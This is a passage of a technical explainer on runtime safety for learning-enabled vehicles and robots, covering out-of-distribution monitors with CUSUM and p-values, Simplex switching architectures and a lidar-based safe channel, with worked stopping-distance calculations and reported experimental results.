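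A test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so its guarantee is about the average time until that happens. For CUSUM with the factor above and δ = 0, a threshold of log 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 frames before a false alarm, which is only about three seconds at 30 frames a second. To guarantee an average of at least an hour, the threshold must be log 108,000. A run of frames with p = 0.01 then triggers an alarm after eight frames instead of three. This adds only a sixth of a second, but the calculation assumes independent frames.

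### A worked system: an autoencoder for emergency braking

In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) built such a monitor for a simulated emergency brake. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour from about 100 metres away. A network uses camera images at 20 frames a second to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and a controller brakes accordingly. The training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. In one test episode with heavier rain, the distance error grew to almost 9 metres and the car crashed.

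The monitor uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. After training on images with little rain, it reconstructs similar images well and heavy rain badly. For each camera image x, the monitor works as follows:

1. Draw N slightly different codes for x and reconstruct an image x̂ from each.
2. Compute the score ‖x − x̂‖², the sum of the squared pixel differences, for each reconstruction.
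3. Convert each score to a p-value using 2,040 calibration images.
4. Combine the N p-values by multiplying factors of the form ε·p^(ε−1) and averaging the product over all ε between 0 and 1. The factor 0.5/√p is the case ε = 0.5.
5. Add the logarithm of the result to a CUSUM sum.

With N = 10, δ = 6 and τ = 156, a frame with a logarithm of 20 adds 14 to the sum, so the twelfth such frame in a row triggers an alarm.

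Cai and Koutsoukos tested 108 episodes with normal rain and 92 in which the rain rose above 20. Every version in the table detected all 92. The version in the last row replaces the autoencoder with a network that maps normal images close to a single point and uses the distance from that point as the score. It combines the p-values of the last 20 frames and has no CUSUM step.

| Version | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay | Time per image |
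|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, N = 5, τ = 42 | 2 | 17.9 frames (0.90 s) | 15 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 5, τ = 49 | 0 | 19.8 frames (0.99 s) | 15 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 10, τ = 156 | 0 | 18.7 frames (0.93 s) | 31 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 20, τ = 240 | 0 | 18.5 frames (0.92 s) | 65 ms |
| Distance to a point, 20 frames | 0 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) | 2 ms |

In the first two rows, raising the threshold removed two false alarms but added two frames of delay. The version with N = 20 is too slow for this system because a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds.

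At 95 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 25 metres during a 0.93-second delay, not counting the distance needed to brake. The delay figure somewhat understates the monitor's performance, because timing starts as soon as the rain setting passes 20, when the distance estimate is still good. On real images from a Ford test vehicle, the N = 10 version took about 12 frames, which was a delay of 1.7 seconds because the camera recorded only seven frames a second.

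Zero false alarms in 108 episodes is weaker evidence of a low false alarm rate than it seems. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that gave few false alarms and a short delay, and they don't describe a separate set of episodes for the search, so they may have tuned these values on the same episodes they used for testing. Even if they didn't, the true rate could be as high as 2.7% per episode at 95% confidence. If every episode lasted seven seconds, as one normal episode did, that would be about 14 false alarms an hour.

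The autoencoder also reacts to details that don't matter for the task. It reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly, which raised the sum even though the rain was light. Weighting each pixel by its influence on the distance estimate reduced this effect but increased the delay at N = 10 to 23.4 frames.

### Why the probabilities don't multiply

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), the earlier version of this work, described the N p-values as independent and uniform. The 2022 paper corrects this. All N reconstructions come from the same image, so an unusual image can give them all small p-values. With the factor 0.5/√p, one p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, but ten nearly identical ones multiply it by 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million. So Ville's inequality doesn't apply, and τ is set empirically, with no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

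Successive frames are also correlated. The camera on a car waiting at a traffic light records nearly the same image hundreds of times. On normal data, three independent frames have a one-in-a-million chance of all producing p-values of 0.01 or less, but three copies of one image have a one-in-a-hundred chance. Koutsoukos notes in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that a martingale over time-correlated inputs keeps growing even on normal data, and uses a short sliding window instead. The window limits this false growth, but the frames inside it are still correlated.

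Combining p-values from several frames can cause too many false alarms even when the frames are independent, if they share one calibration set, because an unlucky set makes every later p-value slightly too small. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard method that multiplies p-values, has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new images as calibration images. With 999 calibration scores and 30 frames a second, a vehicle reaches that ratio in 100 seconds. The conformal martingales that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas study avoid this problem by comparing each observation with all earlier ones, but they still need independent observations.

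### Guarantees for dependent frames

One remedy is to calibrate on whole drives. Ward and colleagues, who monitor two-armed robots, smooth the score over time, take its maximum over each complete run, and set the threshold from the maxima of normal runs. Frames within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The guarantee then applies to whole runs, so with α = 0.01, at most 1% of normal runs have any false alarm. But this level requires at least 99 normal runs for calibration, however many frames each contains.

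A single threshold for the whole run can be too strict at some moments and too lax at others. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold over a robot's task while keeping the limit on false alarms per run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a similar varying threshold but omits the small-sample correction, so it describes its error level as approximate. Thresholds of this kind suit a landing approach, where each run has similar stages, better than city driving.

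Barber and Pananjady instead ask how much ordinary calibration loses when the data are dependent. If scores more than g frames apart are nearly independent and conditions stay the same, their bound for a fixed score is

false-alarm rate ≤ α + g / (n + 1) + 2β(g)

where β(g) measures the dependence that remains across a gap of g frames. Suppose the dependence is negligible after ten seconds, or 300 frames. With 30,000 calibration frames, about 17 minutes of video, a nominal rate of 1% could really be 2%. With 300,000 frames, it could be at most 1.1%. This is reassuring for a threshold on single frames, but the bound doesn't limit how often false alarms come in runs, so it can't justify multiplying p-values. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) takes a different route and learns how much weight to give each calibration score.

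For accumulating evidence, Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, use a bet that tolerates dependence. Let M_t be a measure of tracking quality between 0 and 1, and c the lowest acceptable value. At each frame, the test multiplies its total by

1 + λ_t (c − M_t)

where λ_t depends only on earlier frames. As long as the expected quality, given everything seen so far, is at least c, the factor averages at most 1, so Ville's inequality holds without independence. With c = 0.55 and λ = 0.9, a drop in quality to 0.1 takes the total from 1 past 10 in seven frames.

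With an alarm threshold of 10, the false-alarm rate stayed below the guaranteed limit of 10% on four video collections. Average delays were 21 to 57 frames on three of them and 102 to 178 on the fourth, where objects move slowly and quality declines gradually. But these results come from measuring quality against the true boxes, which a vehicle doesn't have. When Monroy Muñoz and colleagues used the tracker's own confidence instead, one version missed a failure completely because the confidence stayed high. The guarantee applies to the measured quantity, so its usefulness depends on how closely that quantity is linked to real errors.

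Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, use a better signal, because a forecast of where other vehicles will go can be checked moments later. They found that normal forecast errors switch between a low and a high mode, which an ordinary CUSUM can mistake for a lasting change. Their version compares pairs of successive errors with the pairs seen in normal driving, so it learns how often the modes normally switch. On three driving datasets, it cut the detection delay by 15% to 35% at similar false-alarm rates. They prove that the average time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. But the proof leaves a constant unspecified, so a team still has to find the threshold by testing.

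Their method also decides only once every 50 errors, or every five seconds at ten forecasts a second. That is fast enough to notice that snow has made the forecasts unreliable, but far too slow for a pedestrian stepping into the road. A vehicle might therefore combine a very high threshold on single frames, to catch sudden, extreme scores, with a CUSUM, to catch gradual changes. The false alarms from the two rules add up, so keeping the total to one an hour would limit each rule to about one every two hours.

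## Switching to a safer channel with a Simplex architecture

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can respond without relying on the rejected output. In a Simplex architecture, a decision module switches control from a high-performance controller to a simpler one that engineers have verified. Engineers developed this design before modern perception networks, for a different problem.

### From factory upgrades to unverifiable software

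Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s so that factories and defence systems could change their control software while it was running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never adopted a successful process improvement because the last change to its control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new software makes the system fail.

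Simplex instead checks what a controller does to the machine. The new controller may issue different commands from the old one, provided the machine stays within limits engineers set in advance. In one demonstration, visitors could rewrite the software balancing an inverted pendulum while it was running, and could insert any bug they liked without making the balancing worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

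In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha calls the general principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with sorting. A fast, unverified sorting program runs alongside a slow, verified one. A checker tests whether the fast program's list is in order, and the slow program takes over if the list is out of order or late. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks only whether the simple controller could still recover after the vehicle carried out the command.

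Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one can handle.

A Simplex architecture has three parts:

- The **high-performance controller** normally drives. It can be a neural network, and engineers don't have to prove anything about it.
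- The **safe controller** does less, but engineers have verified it. In a car, it might only brake while staying in the lane.
- The **decision module** chooses which controller's commands reach the brakes and steering. Engineers have to verify it too.

In a vehicle that relies on a perception network, each controller is part of a channel that also includes sensors and the software that interprets their data. The safe channel should not use the main channel's perception network.

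### The recoverable region

No safe controller can prevent every accident. If a car is ten metres from a wall at 20 metres a second, it will hit the wall even under full braking. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the vehicle safe from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe state and satisfies

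if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

where s is the current state, β(s) is the safe controller's command in that state, and f gives the state one time step later. For a rover whose safe controller simply brakes with deceleration a, a state is recoverable if v²/(2a) < d, where v is the speed and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The switch has to happen inside this region, because the proof of safety doesn't cover any state outside it. The decision module therefore has to check the next command as well as the current state, since that command could take the vehicle out of the region. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 43 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the decision module checks it every tenth of a second. If the car holds its speed for one step, it will be 41 metres away and need 40 metres to stop, so the command is acceptable. If it accelerates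 at 3 m/s² instead, it will be just under 41 metres away and need 41.2 metres to stop, so the decision module must reject that command and brake immediately.

Phan and colleagues describe three ways to make this check. The decision module can simulate one step, or compute every state the vehicle could reach within one step if its behaviour is uncertain. It can also shrink the region by the furthest the state could move in one step, and switch as soon as the vehicle leaves the smaller region. This last check is quick, but it can trigger a switch when the actual command was harmless.

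Engineers often start from the safe controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it brings the system back to a stable condition. But a robot can follow a path stably and still swing into an obstacle, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. For a delivery robot on a pavement two metres wide, they therefore exclude all states more than one metre from the path. They also require that the robot can't leave the remaining set while the safe controller is driving.

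The region is valid only while the vehicle behaves as its model predicts. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. If worn brakes can slow a car at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a decision module designed for a stopping distance of 40 metres will switch too late.

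### How early the alarm must come

Detecting an error and switching channels also take time, and the car keeps moving meanwhile. If the total delay is t, the distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. A delay of 0.5 seconds for detection and switching adds 10 metres. The first image that justifies an alarm must therefore come at least 50 metres before the obstacle. If it comes at 45 metres, only 35 are left for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

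A monitor that takes 0.93 seconds, like the autoencoder Cai and Koutsoukos tested, would raise the required distance to almost 59 metres, excluding the time to switch. At 30 metres a second, even the half-second delay requires 105 metres. A team can also calculate a speed limit from the sensors' range. If the sensors detect obstacles reliably only up to 60 metres away, a car with a half-second delay should drive no faster than about 22 metres a second.

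### Switching on the vehicle's state or on doubt about perception

A decision module can switch to the safer channel when the vehicle is close to the edge of the recoverable region, or when a runtime monitor flags the perception output as suspect. Switching based on the vehicle's state doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the module responds the same way whether a bug, a cyber-attack or a badly trained controller pushes the vehicle towards the edge.

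The decision module has to know the system's state. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that the machine's states are observable, and Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the full state, noting that reconstructing it from partial information is error-prone. This assumption is mild for a pendulum because sensors measure its angles directly, but on a road, the distance to the nearest obstacle may come from the same network that the architecture is supposed to guard against.

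Suppose the car is 45 metres from a stopped vehicle and the network overestimates the distance by 9 metres, about the largest error in the heavy-rain episode that ended in a crash. The decision module uses the estimate of 54 metres, which is more than the required 50, and leaves the main channel in control. If the network misses the vehicle altogether, the module has no distance to check and the road seems clear. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Simplex layer for systems built on large pretrained models, but warns that perception errors carry over into the description of the world that later software uses. It calls for perception components to report "unknown" when the conditions for trusting them no longer hold.

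A perception alarm can trigger a switch while the estimated state still looks safe. The alarm fails when the monitor misses an error, such as a confident mistake on an ordinary image. It can also come too late, after the main channel has driven the car out of the recoverable region.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals with late alarms by planning a fallback before an alarm occurs. At every step, the controller computes a fallback plan that reaches a safe set of states within a fixed number of steps, where the vehicle uses only separate fallback measurements. The plan allows for perception errors up to a stated limit, and the monitor has to detect larger ones. The proof that such a plan always exists holds only if the monitor detects all of these larger errors.

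With an allowance of 5 metres for distance errors, the car would keep 55 metres from obstacles instead of 50, and a monitor would catch errors above 5 metres. This seems better than using either trigger alone, because small errors can no longer cause an accident and large ones raise an alarm. It doesn't help with missed objects, which have no estimated distance and therefore no distance error to limit. The decision module needs another source of information to detect those, so designs such as Perception Simplex add an independent obstacle detector.

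### Switching back without rapid alternation

According to Phan and colleagues, the safe controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. In a car, a single false alarm would therefore end the journey. Returning control as soon as the state is acceptable again creates a different problem.

Suppose a decision module uses only the current state and brakes whenever the distance to the obstacle is no more than the required distance. At 20 metres a second and 50 metres from the obstacle, the car starts braking. A tenth of a second later, it is travelling at 19.5 metres a second and is 48.0 metres away. The required distance is now 47.8 metres, so the decision module returns control to the main channel. If the main channel holds that speed for one step, the distance falls to 46.1 metres, below the required distance, and the car brakes again. The two channels could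 alternate several times a second. This wears out the brakes, and Jäger and colleagues note that switching too often can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

The usual way to prevent rapid switching between channels is hysteresis, which makes the condition for returning to the main channel stricter than the condition for staying in it. A car might start braking at 50 metres but return to the main channel only when it has 20 metres more than it needs. Another way is to set a dwell time, a minimum period for which the safe controller stays in control.

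Phan and colleagues propose simulating the main controller for several steps and returning control to it only if no new switch would follow. A simpler option they give is to require a minimum distance from the switching boundary. In their experiments, the exact values made little difference. The condition for switching back doesn't affect safety in their design, because the decision module still checks every command after control returns.

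A low score after control returns to the main channel doesn't guarantee that perception is correct, because the monitor may be missing an error. A team can still set a lower threshold for returning control than for raising an alarm. For example, if an alarm requires a feature distance above 12, control might return only after the feature distance stays below 9 for two seconds. But a car that has stopped behind an unfamiliar scooter keeps recording nearly the same image, so the feature distance may never fall. A person or another sensor then needs to confirm that the car can continue.

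### Retraining the main controller: Neural Simplex

Returning control to the main controller makes more sense if it is less likely to repeat its mistake. In Neural Simplex, the main controller is a neural network, and an additional module retrains it while the safe controller drives. The network continues to propose commands, but the vehicle doesn't carry them out. Instead, the module simulates each command one step ahead and assigns it a reward. Commands that would have taken the vehicle out of the recoverable region get a large negative reward, and the others get a reward for performance.

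Phan and colleagues found that the network needs to learn from its own bad commands. They trained controllers for a simulated inverted pendulum with two learning algorithms, for a million time steps each. In one version, they replaced each bad command in the training data with the safe controller's command. In the other, they kept the bad command and added a penalty. They then tested every controller from the same 1,000 random starting states. The controllers trained with replacement issued a command that would take the pendulum out of the recoverable region in every test run, while those trained with penalties never did.

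*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) nevertheless recommends using the safe controller's commands for retraining during operation, because this avoids the extra work of simulation. The pendulum result is a reason to be careful about doing so, although it concerns initial training rather than retraining.

Neural Simplex is harder to apply to a perception network. The recoverable region identifies bad driving commands, but an alarm about an image doesn't supply the correct label for retraining. Retraining also changes the network's feature vectors and activation patterns, so a monitor built from the old ones would have to be rebuilt and retested.

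### Checking plans: Black-Box Simplex

Verifying a safe controller can be difficult, especially for vehicles with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their design replaces the verified controller with a stored sequence of commands that the decision module has already checked. At each step:

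1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. An unverified backup controller adds further commands that are meant to bring the vehicle to safety.
3. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards, the new sequence replaces the stored one. If not, or if time runs out, the decision module keeps the old sequence.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

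The car is again travelling at 20 metres a second, now with 43 metres of clear road ahead. The sequence "hold speed for one step, then brake to a stop" needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres, so the decision module accepts it. One step later, 41 metres are left. A new sequence of the same kind would also need 42 metres, so the decision module rejects it. The car instead carries out the next command in the stored sequence, which is to brake, and stops in 40 metres.

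Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe stored sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. This is because the stored sequence remains safe as the vehicle follows it and can be replaced only by another safe one. A decision module that rejected everything would also meet this condition, so they also prove that the main controller is never overruled under three further conditions. Its commands must always be recoverable, the backup controller must find a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence.

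Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The backup controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the minimum separation was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex, which therefore caused smaller detours. With fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

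Checking a sequence can take longer than the time available. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating a one-minute sequence for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe by following the stored sequence, but the main controller would often lose control. Simpler systems are much faster to check. For seven robots with uncertain positions and speeds, calculating all the states they could reach took about 1.5 milliseconds.

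Black-Box Simplex still needs an accurate model and a correct estimate of the state, or at least of the state's uncertainty. If the perception network misses a pedestrian, the simulation omits that pedestrian too, and the decision module may accept a sequence that hits them.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two working systems that also guard against crashes, delays and cyber-attacks. Both use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts. The neural network runs on an ordinary Linux system in one part, and the safe controller, the decision module and the connection to the motors run in a protected part. If the Linux system hangs, the protected part can still take over.

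Their first system balances a pole at the end of a rotating arm. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The team approximated the recoverable region by the largest ellipsoid they could fit inside it,

xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix calculated in advance. The decision module switches to the safe controller when this value reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it falls below 0.1. Because the expression is quadratic, 0.1 corresponds to about 32% of the way from the balanced position to the edge. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability. The safe controller then brought it back, and the network resumed control.

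The decision module ran every 2 milliseconds and also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time. In 10,000 measurements, the full path from sensor to network and back took at most 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond control period. Nesti and colleagues checked the current state instead of the predicted one because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was conservative. They acknowledge that a guarantee would require checking the predicted state, although checking only the current state never caused a failure in their tests.

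The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. No simple equation describes everything that could go wrong, so the team defined three zones by the distance to obstacles. The safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 metres a second in the outermost zone and 1 metre a second in the next. In the innermost zone, the rover stops and waits for a person to approve its restart. A lidar measures the distances ten times a second, and each scan is reduced to three values, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side.

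A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within one scan, or 100 milliseconds. In another run, the team simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres a second. The zones limited the speed where needed, and the rover finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. The front zones also prevented collisions at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres a second. The side zones leave a smaller safety margin, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor.

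These experiments show that the switching works on real hardware, but they hardly test perception errors. The rover used its camera only to find a QR code at the end of the course. The steering network received the same three lidar distances as the decision module, so a lidar fault could cause errors in both. Nesti and colleagues mention uncertainty estimates and OOD detection as possible additional triggers and leave them to future work.

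### Choosing among several safe controllers

If a cautious safe controller has a small recoverable region, the decision module must intervene early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the module several safe controllers to choose from. The main controller may continue as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the decision module can also switch to a faster safe controller once the robot is within that controller's recoverable region.

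One test of this approach used a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. One safe controller drives at 1 metre a second and the other at 1.5, and the slower one has the larger region. Calculating the regions in advance took about 100 minutes for each controller. The regions depend on how sharply the path bends, so the decision module uses only those that match the bends ahead.

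In 1,000 simulated runs of each set-up, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. With both safe controllers available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path when the decision module intervened, compared with 0.41 for the slower controller alone and 0.39 for the faster one alone. Having both therefore let the robot stray only a few centimetres further before the module intervened. Recovery took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for the slower controller and 2.3 for the faster one. The robot never exceeded the one-metre limit, even though the decision module predicted only one 0.05-second step ahead.

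A single step was far too short on the real robot. The table combines tests on three circular paths and gives the largest deviation, then the number of safety violations and interventions.

| Prediction | Slower controller | Faster controller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m, 10 in 16 | 9.46 m, 9 in 20 | 10.82 m, 8 in 12 |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m, 13 in 24 | 2.31 m, 14 in 18 | 1.96 m, 9 in 16 |
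| 0.5 s | 0.94 m, 0 in 41 | 0.94 m, 0 in 45 | 1.11 m, 3 in 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m, 0 in 25 | 0.68 m, 0 in 21 | 0.58 m, 0 in 24 |

The mathematical guarantee failed because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting further ahead compensated by triggering earlier interventions, but the team had to find the right prediction length by experiment. With a prediction of 0.5 seconds, only the combination of both controllers broke the limit, and the violations occurred when the decision module switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. These results suggest that a second safe controller brings a small gain but also gives the system another way to fail.

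The decision itself took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. In a final test on an urban track, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Excluding the start and end of each run, the decision module intervened three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path.

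## Building the safe channel, and what to do without one

A controller that only brakes is easy to write and verify, but knowing when to brake is hard because the safe channel has to find obstacles without the perception network it backs up. Ferreira and colleagues point out that in many real systems it is hard to design a simple controller that can work out where things are without machine learning. A second network in the safe channel would bring back software that nobody can verify.

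A safe channel can work with less information, though. To avoid a collision, a car has to detect a solid object in its way and estimate how far off it is, but it doesn't have to identify the object as a pedestrian, a scooter or a fallen crate. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a safe channel built on this idea.

They concentrate on missed obstacles because of four fatal crashes of vehicles under automated control, all with published investigation reports. In three of them, the system didn't detect the truck, trailer or crash cushion ahead. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person, which can't happen in a safe channel that doesn't classify anything.

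For each obstacle, the safe channel needs only a distance and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The design limits overestimates of distance because they can cause a crash, whereas underestimates make the ride less comfortable. The safe channel can ignore anything completely hidden behind a wall, because a car that avoids the wall avoids the hidden object too.

### A lidar algorithm with a provable limit

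A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction it measures a column of points, from the road near the car up to whatever stands further away. Perception Simplex uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, which has no learned weights and works through each column from the bottom:

1. It assumes that the lowest point is on the road.
2. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next.
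3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks that point and all the points above it as part of an obstacle.
4. It groups neighbouring marked points into separate obstacles.

The third step provably detects a van if two beams hit its vertical back. The line from the last road point to the first point on the van has some slope α, and the line from there to the second point has a slope of 90 degrees. The two changes in slope are α and 90 − α, so at least one of them is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on the angle. A point 0.2 metres above the road and 1 metre beyond the last road point gives a slope of 11 degrees, which is enough. At the same height but 2 metres beyond, the slope is 6 degrees, and the algorithm treats the obstacle as road.

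Beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle has to be taller for a beam or two to hit it. Bansal and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable height at each distance and drew a straight line that never falls below it. The algorithm then always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar's beam angles, its height above the road and the 10-degree threshold. For the 64-laser lidar on Waymo's cars, the exact minimum height stayed below half a metre out to the full range of 75 metres.

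For example, if k = 0.01 and b = 0.15, with heights and distances in metres, an obstacle 0.75 metres high is certain to be detected up to 60 metres away, because 0.01 × 60 + 0.15 = 0.75. For an obstacle 0.3 metres high, the limit is 15 metres.

The bound holds only under certain conditions. Every beam that hits something solid must return a measurable signal, which may not happen in fog, smoke, dust or rain, or on very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle. On the Waymo cars, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, so the car needs extra sensors mounted lower down to cover that area. The algorithm also can't detect a surface that rises at less than 10 degrees, such as a shallow ramp.

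### From detection range to a safe speed

If the safe channel always detects an obstacle by distance D, the car must be able to stop within D. Setting the stopping distance vL + v²/(2a), with L as the total delay, equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_safe = √( (aL)² + 2aD ) − aL

Bansal and colleagues set D to the detection range minus a small safety margin. With a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a half-second delay, the car can travel at about 22 metres per second with the example's 60-metre range, but only 10 with the 15-metre range. The speed limit therefore depends heavily on the height of the smallest obstacle the car must be sure to detect, which Bansal and colleagues leave for regulators to set.

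Weather lowers the limit further. Their rule of thumb is that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 75 metres becomes 7.5 metres in haze, which allows a speed of 6.5 metres a second with the same brakes and delay. In dense fog it becomes 0.75 metres, which is inside the 6.7-metre blind zone, so no speed is safe.

### The override and how it performed

The safe channel compares its own list of obstacles with the network's. If the network has reported something that covers an obstacle, the main channel keeps control. If it hasn't, the safe channel checks whether the car and the obstacle could reach the same place within the time the car needs to stop, and brakes if they could. It also holds the car below the safe speed.

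This comparison is itself a runtime monitor, and it can catch objects the network missed, which have no bounding box to score. It uses no training data, so it doesn't depend on whether the scene resembles the data the network was trained on.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded drives. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were outside the blind zone and posed a collision risk. An automatic check confirmed that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these. The team examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases, the labelled box was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts.

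Zero misses in 7,565 is a strong result for clear weather. However, the system's designers judged the doubtful cases themselves. The test also didn't measure how often the algorithm reports obstacles that aren't there, and a safe channel that brakes for these would soon be unusable.

The team then tested the whole design in a driving simulator, with Baidu's Apollo software as the main channel. The car started between 10 and 100 metres behind another vehicle, at speeds from 5 to 40 metres a second. To inject a fault, the team deleted that vehicle from the list of objects the main channel passed to the safe channel. For comparison, it simulated Apollo without a safe channel, and full braking from the first moment, which is the best any safe channel could do. The team ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,400 runs.

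The calculated safe speed was 17.71 metres a second (64 kilometres an hour), assuming a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high. This speed implies a detection range of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar reaches 100 metres. The simulated lidar has 32 lasers covering 41 degrees, while Waymo's has 64 covering 20 degrees, so the simulated beams are about four times as far apart. A denser lidar would raise the safe speed without any change to the software.

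Below the safe speed, the car with the injected fault had the same outcomes as one that braked fully at once. Both still crashed in some runs that began too close to the obstacle. At 15 metres a second, for example, the car needs 15 metres to stop, and some runs began only 10 metres away. Above the safe speed, the car with the fault crashed more often than the one that braked immediately, but it still stopped in time in some runs because the straight-line bound is conservative.

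The assumed delay of 10 milliseconds looks too short. The team measured an average of about 8 milliseconds for the safe channel's calculations, but they could take up to 48 if the slowest detection and the slowest decision coincide. A 48-millisecond delay lowers the safe speed only from 17.7 to about 17.4 metres a second, so the conclusion still holds. A real car would also need time for the lidar scan and for the brakes to build up pressure.

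### What Perception Simplex does not cover

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles that the network misses. It also applies to missed obstacles that are moving away from the car, because they leave more room to stop. It does not apply to a cyclist crossing the road or a car approaching head-on, although braking still reduces the speed of impact in those cases.

The safe channel doesn't classify obstacles, so it can't correct a wrong label. If the network reports the scooter as a car, both lists contain an object at that position, and the safe channel does nothing. The main channel may then predict the scooter's movements as if it were a car. The safe channel may also brake for a drifting plastic bag that the network correctly ignores.

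The safe channel also can't determine whether braking is the best response. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the safe channel brakes. Once the network detects it, the main channel regains control, even if it then hits the deer to avoid a worse collision with other vehicles.

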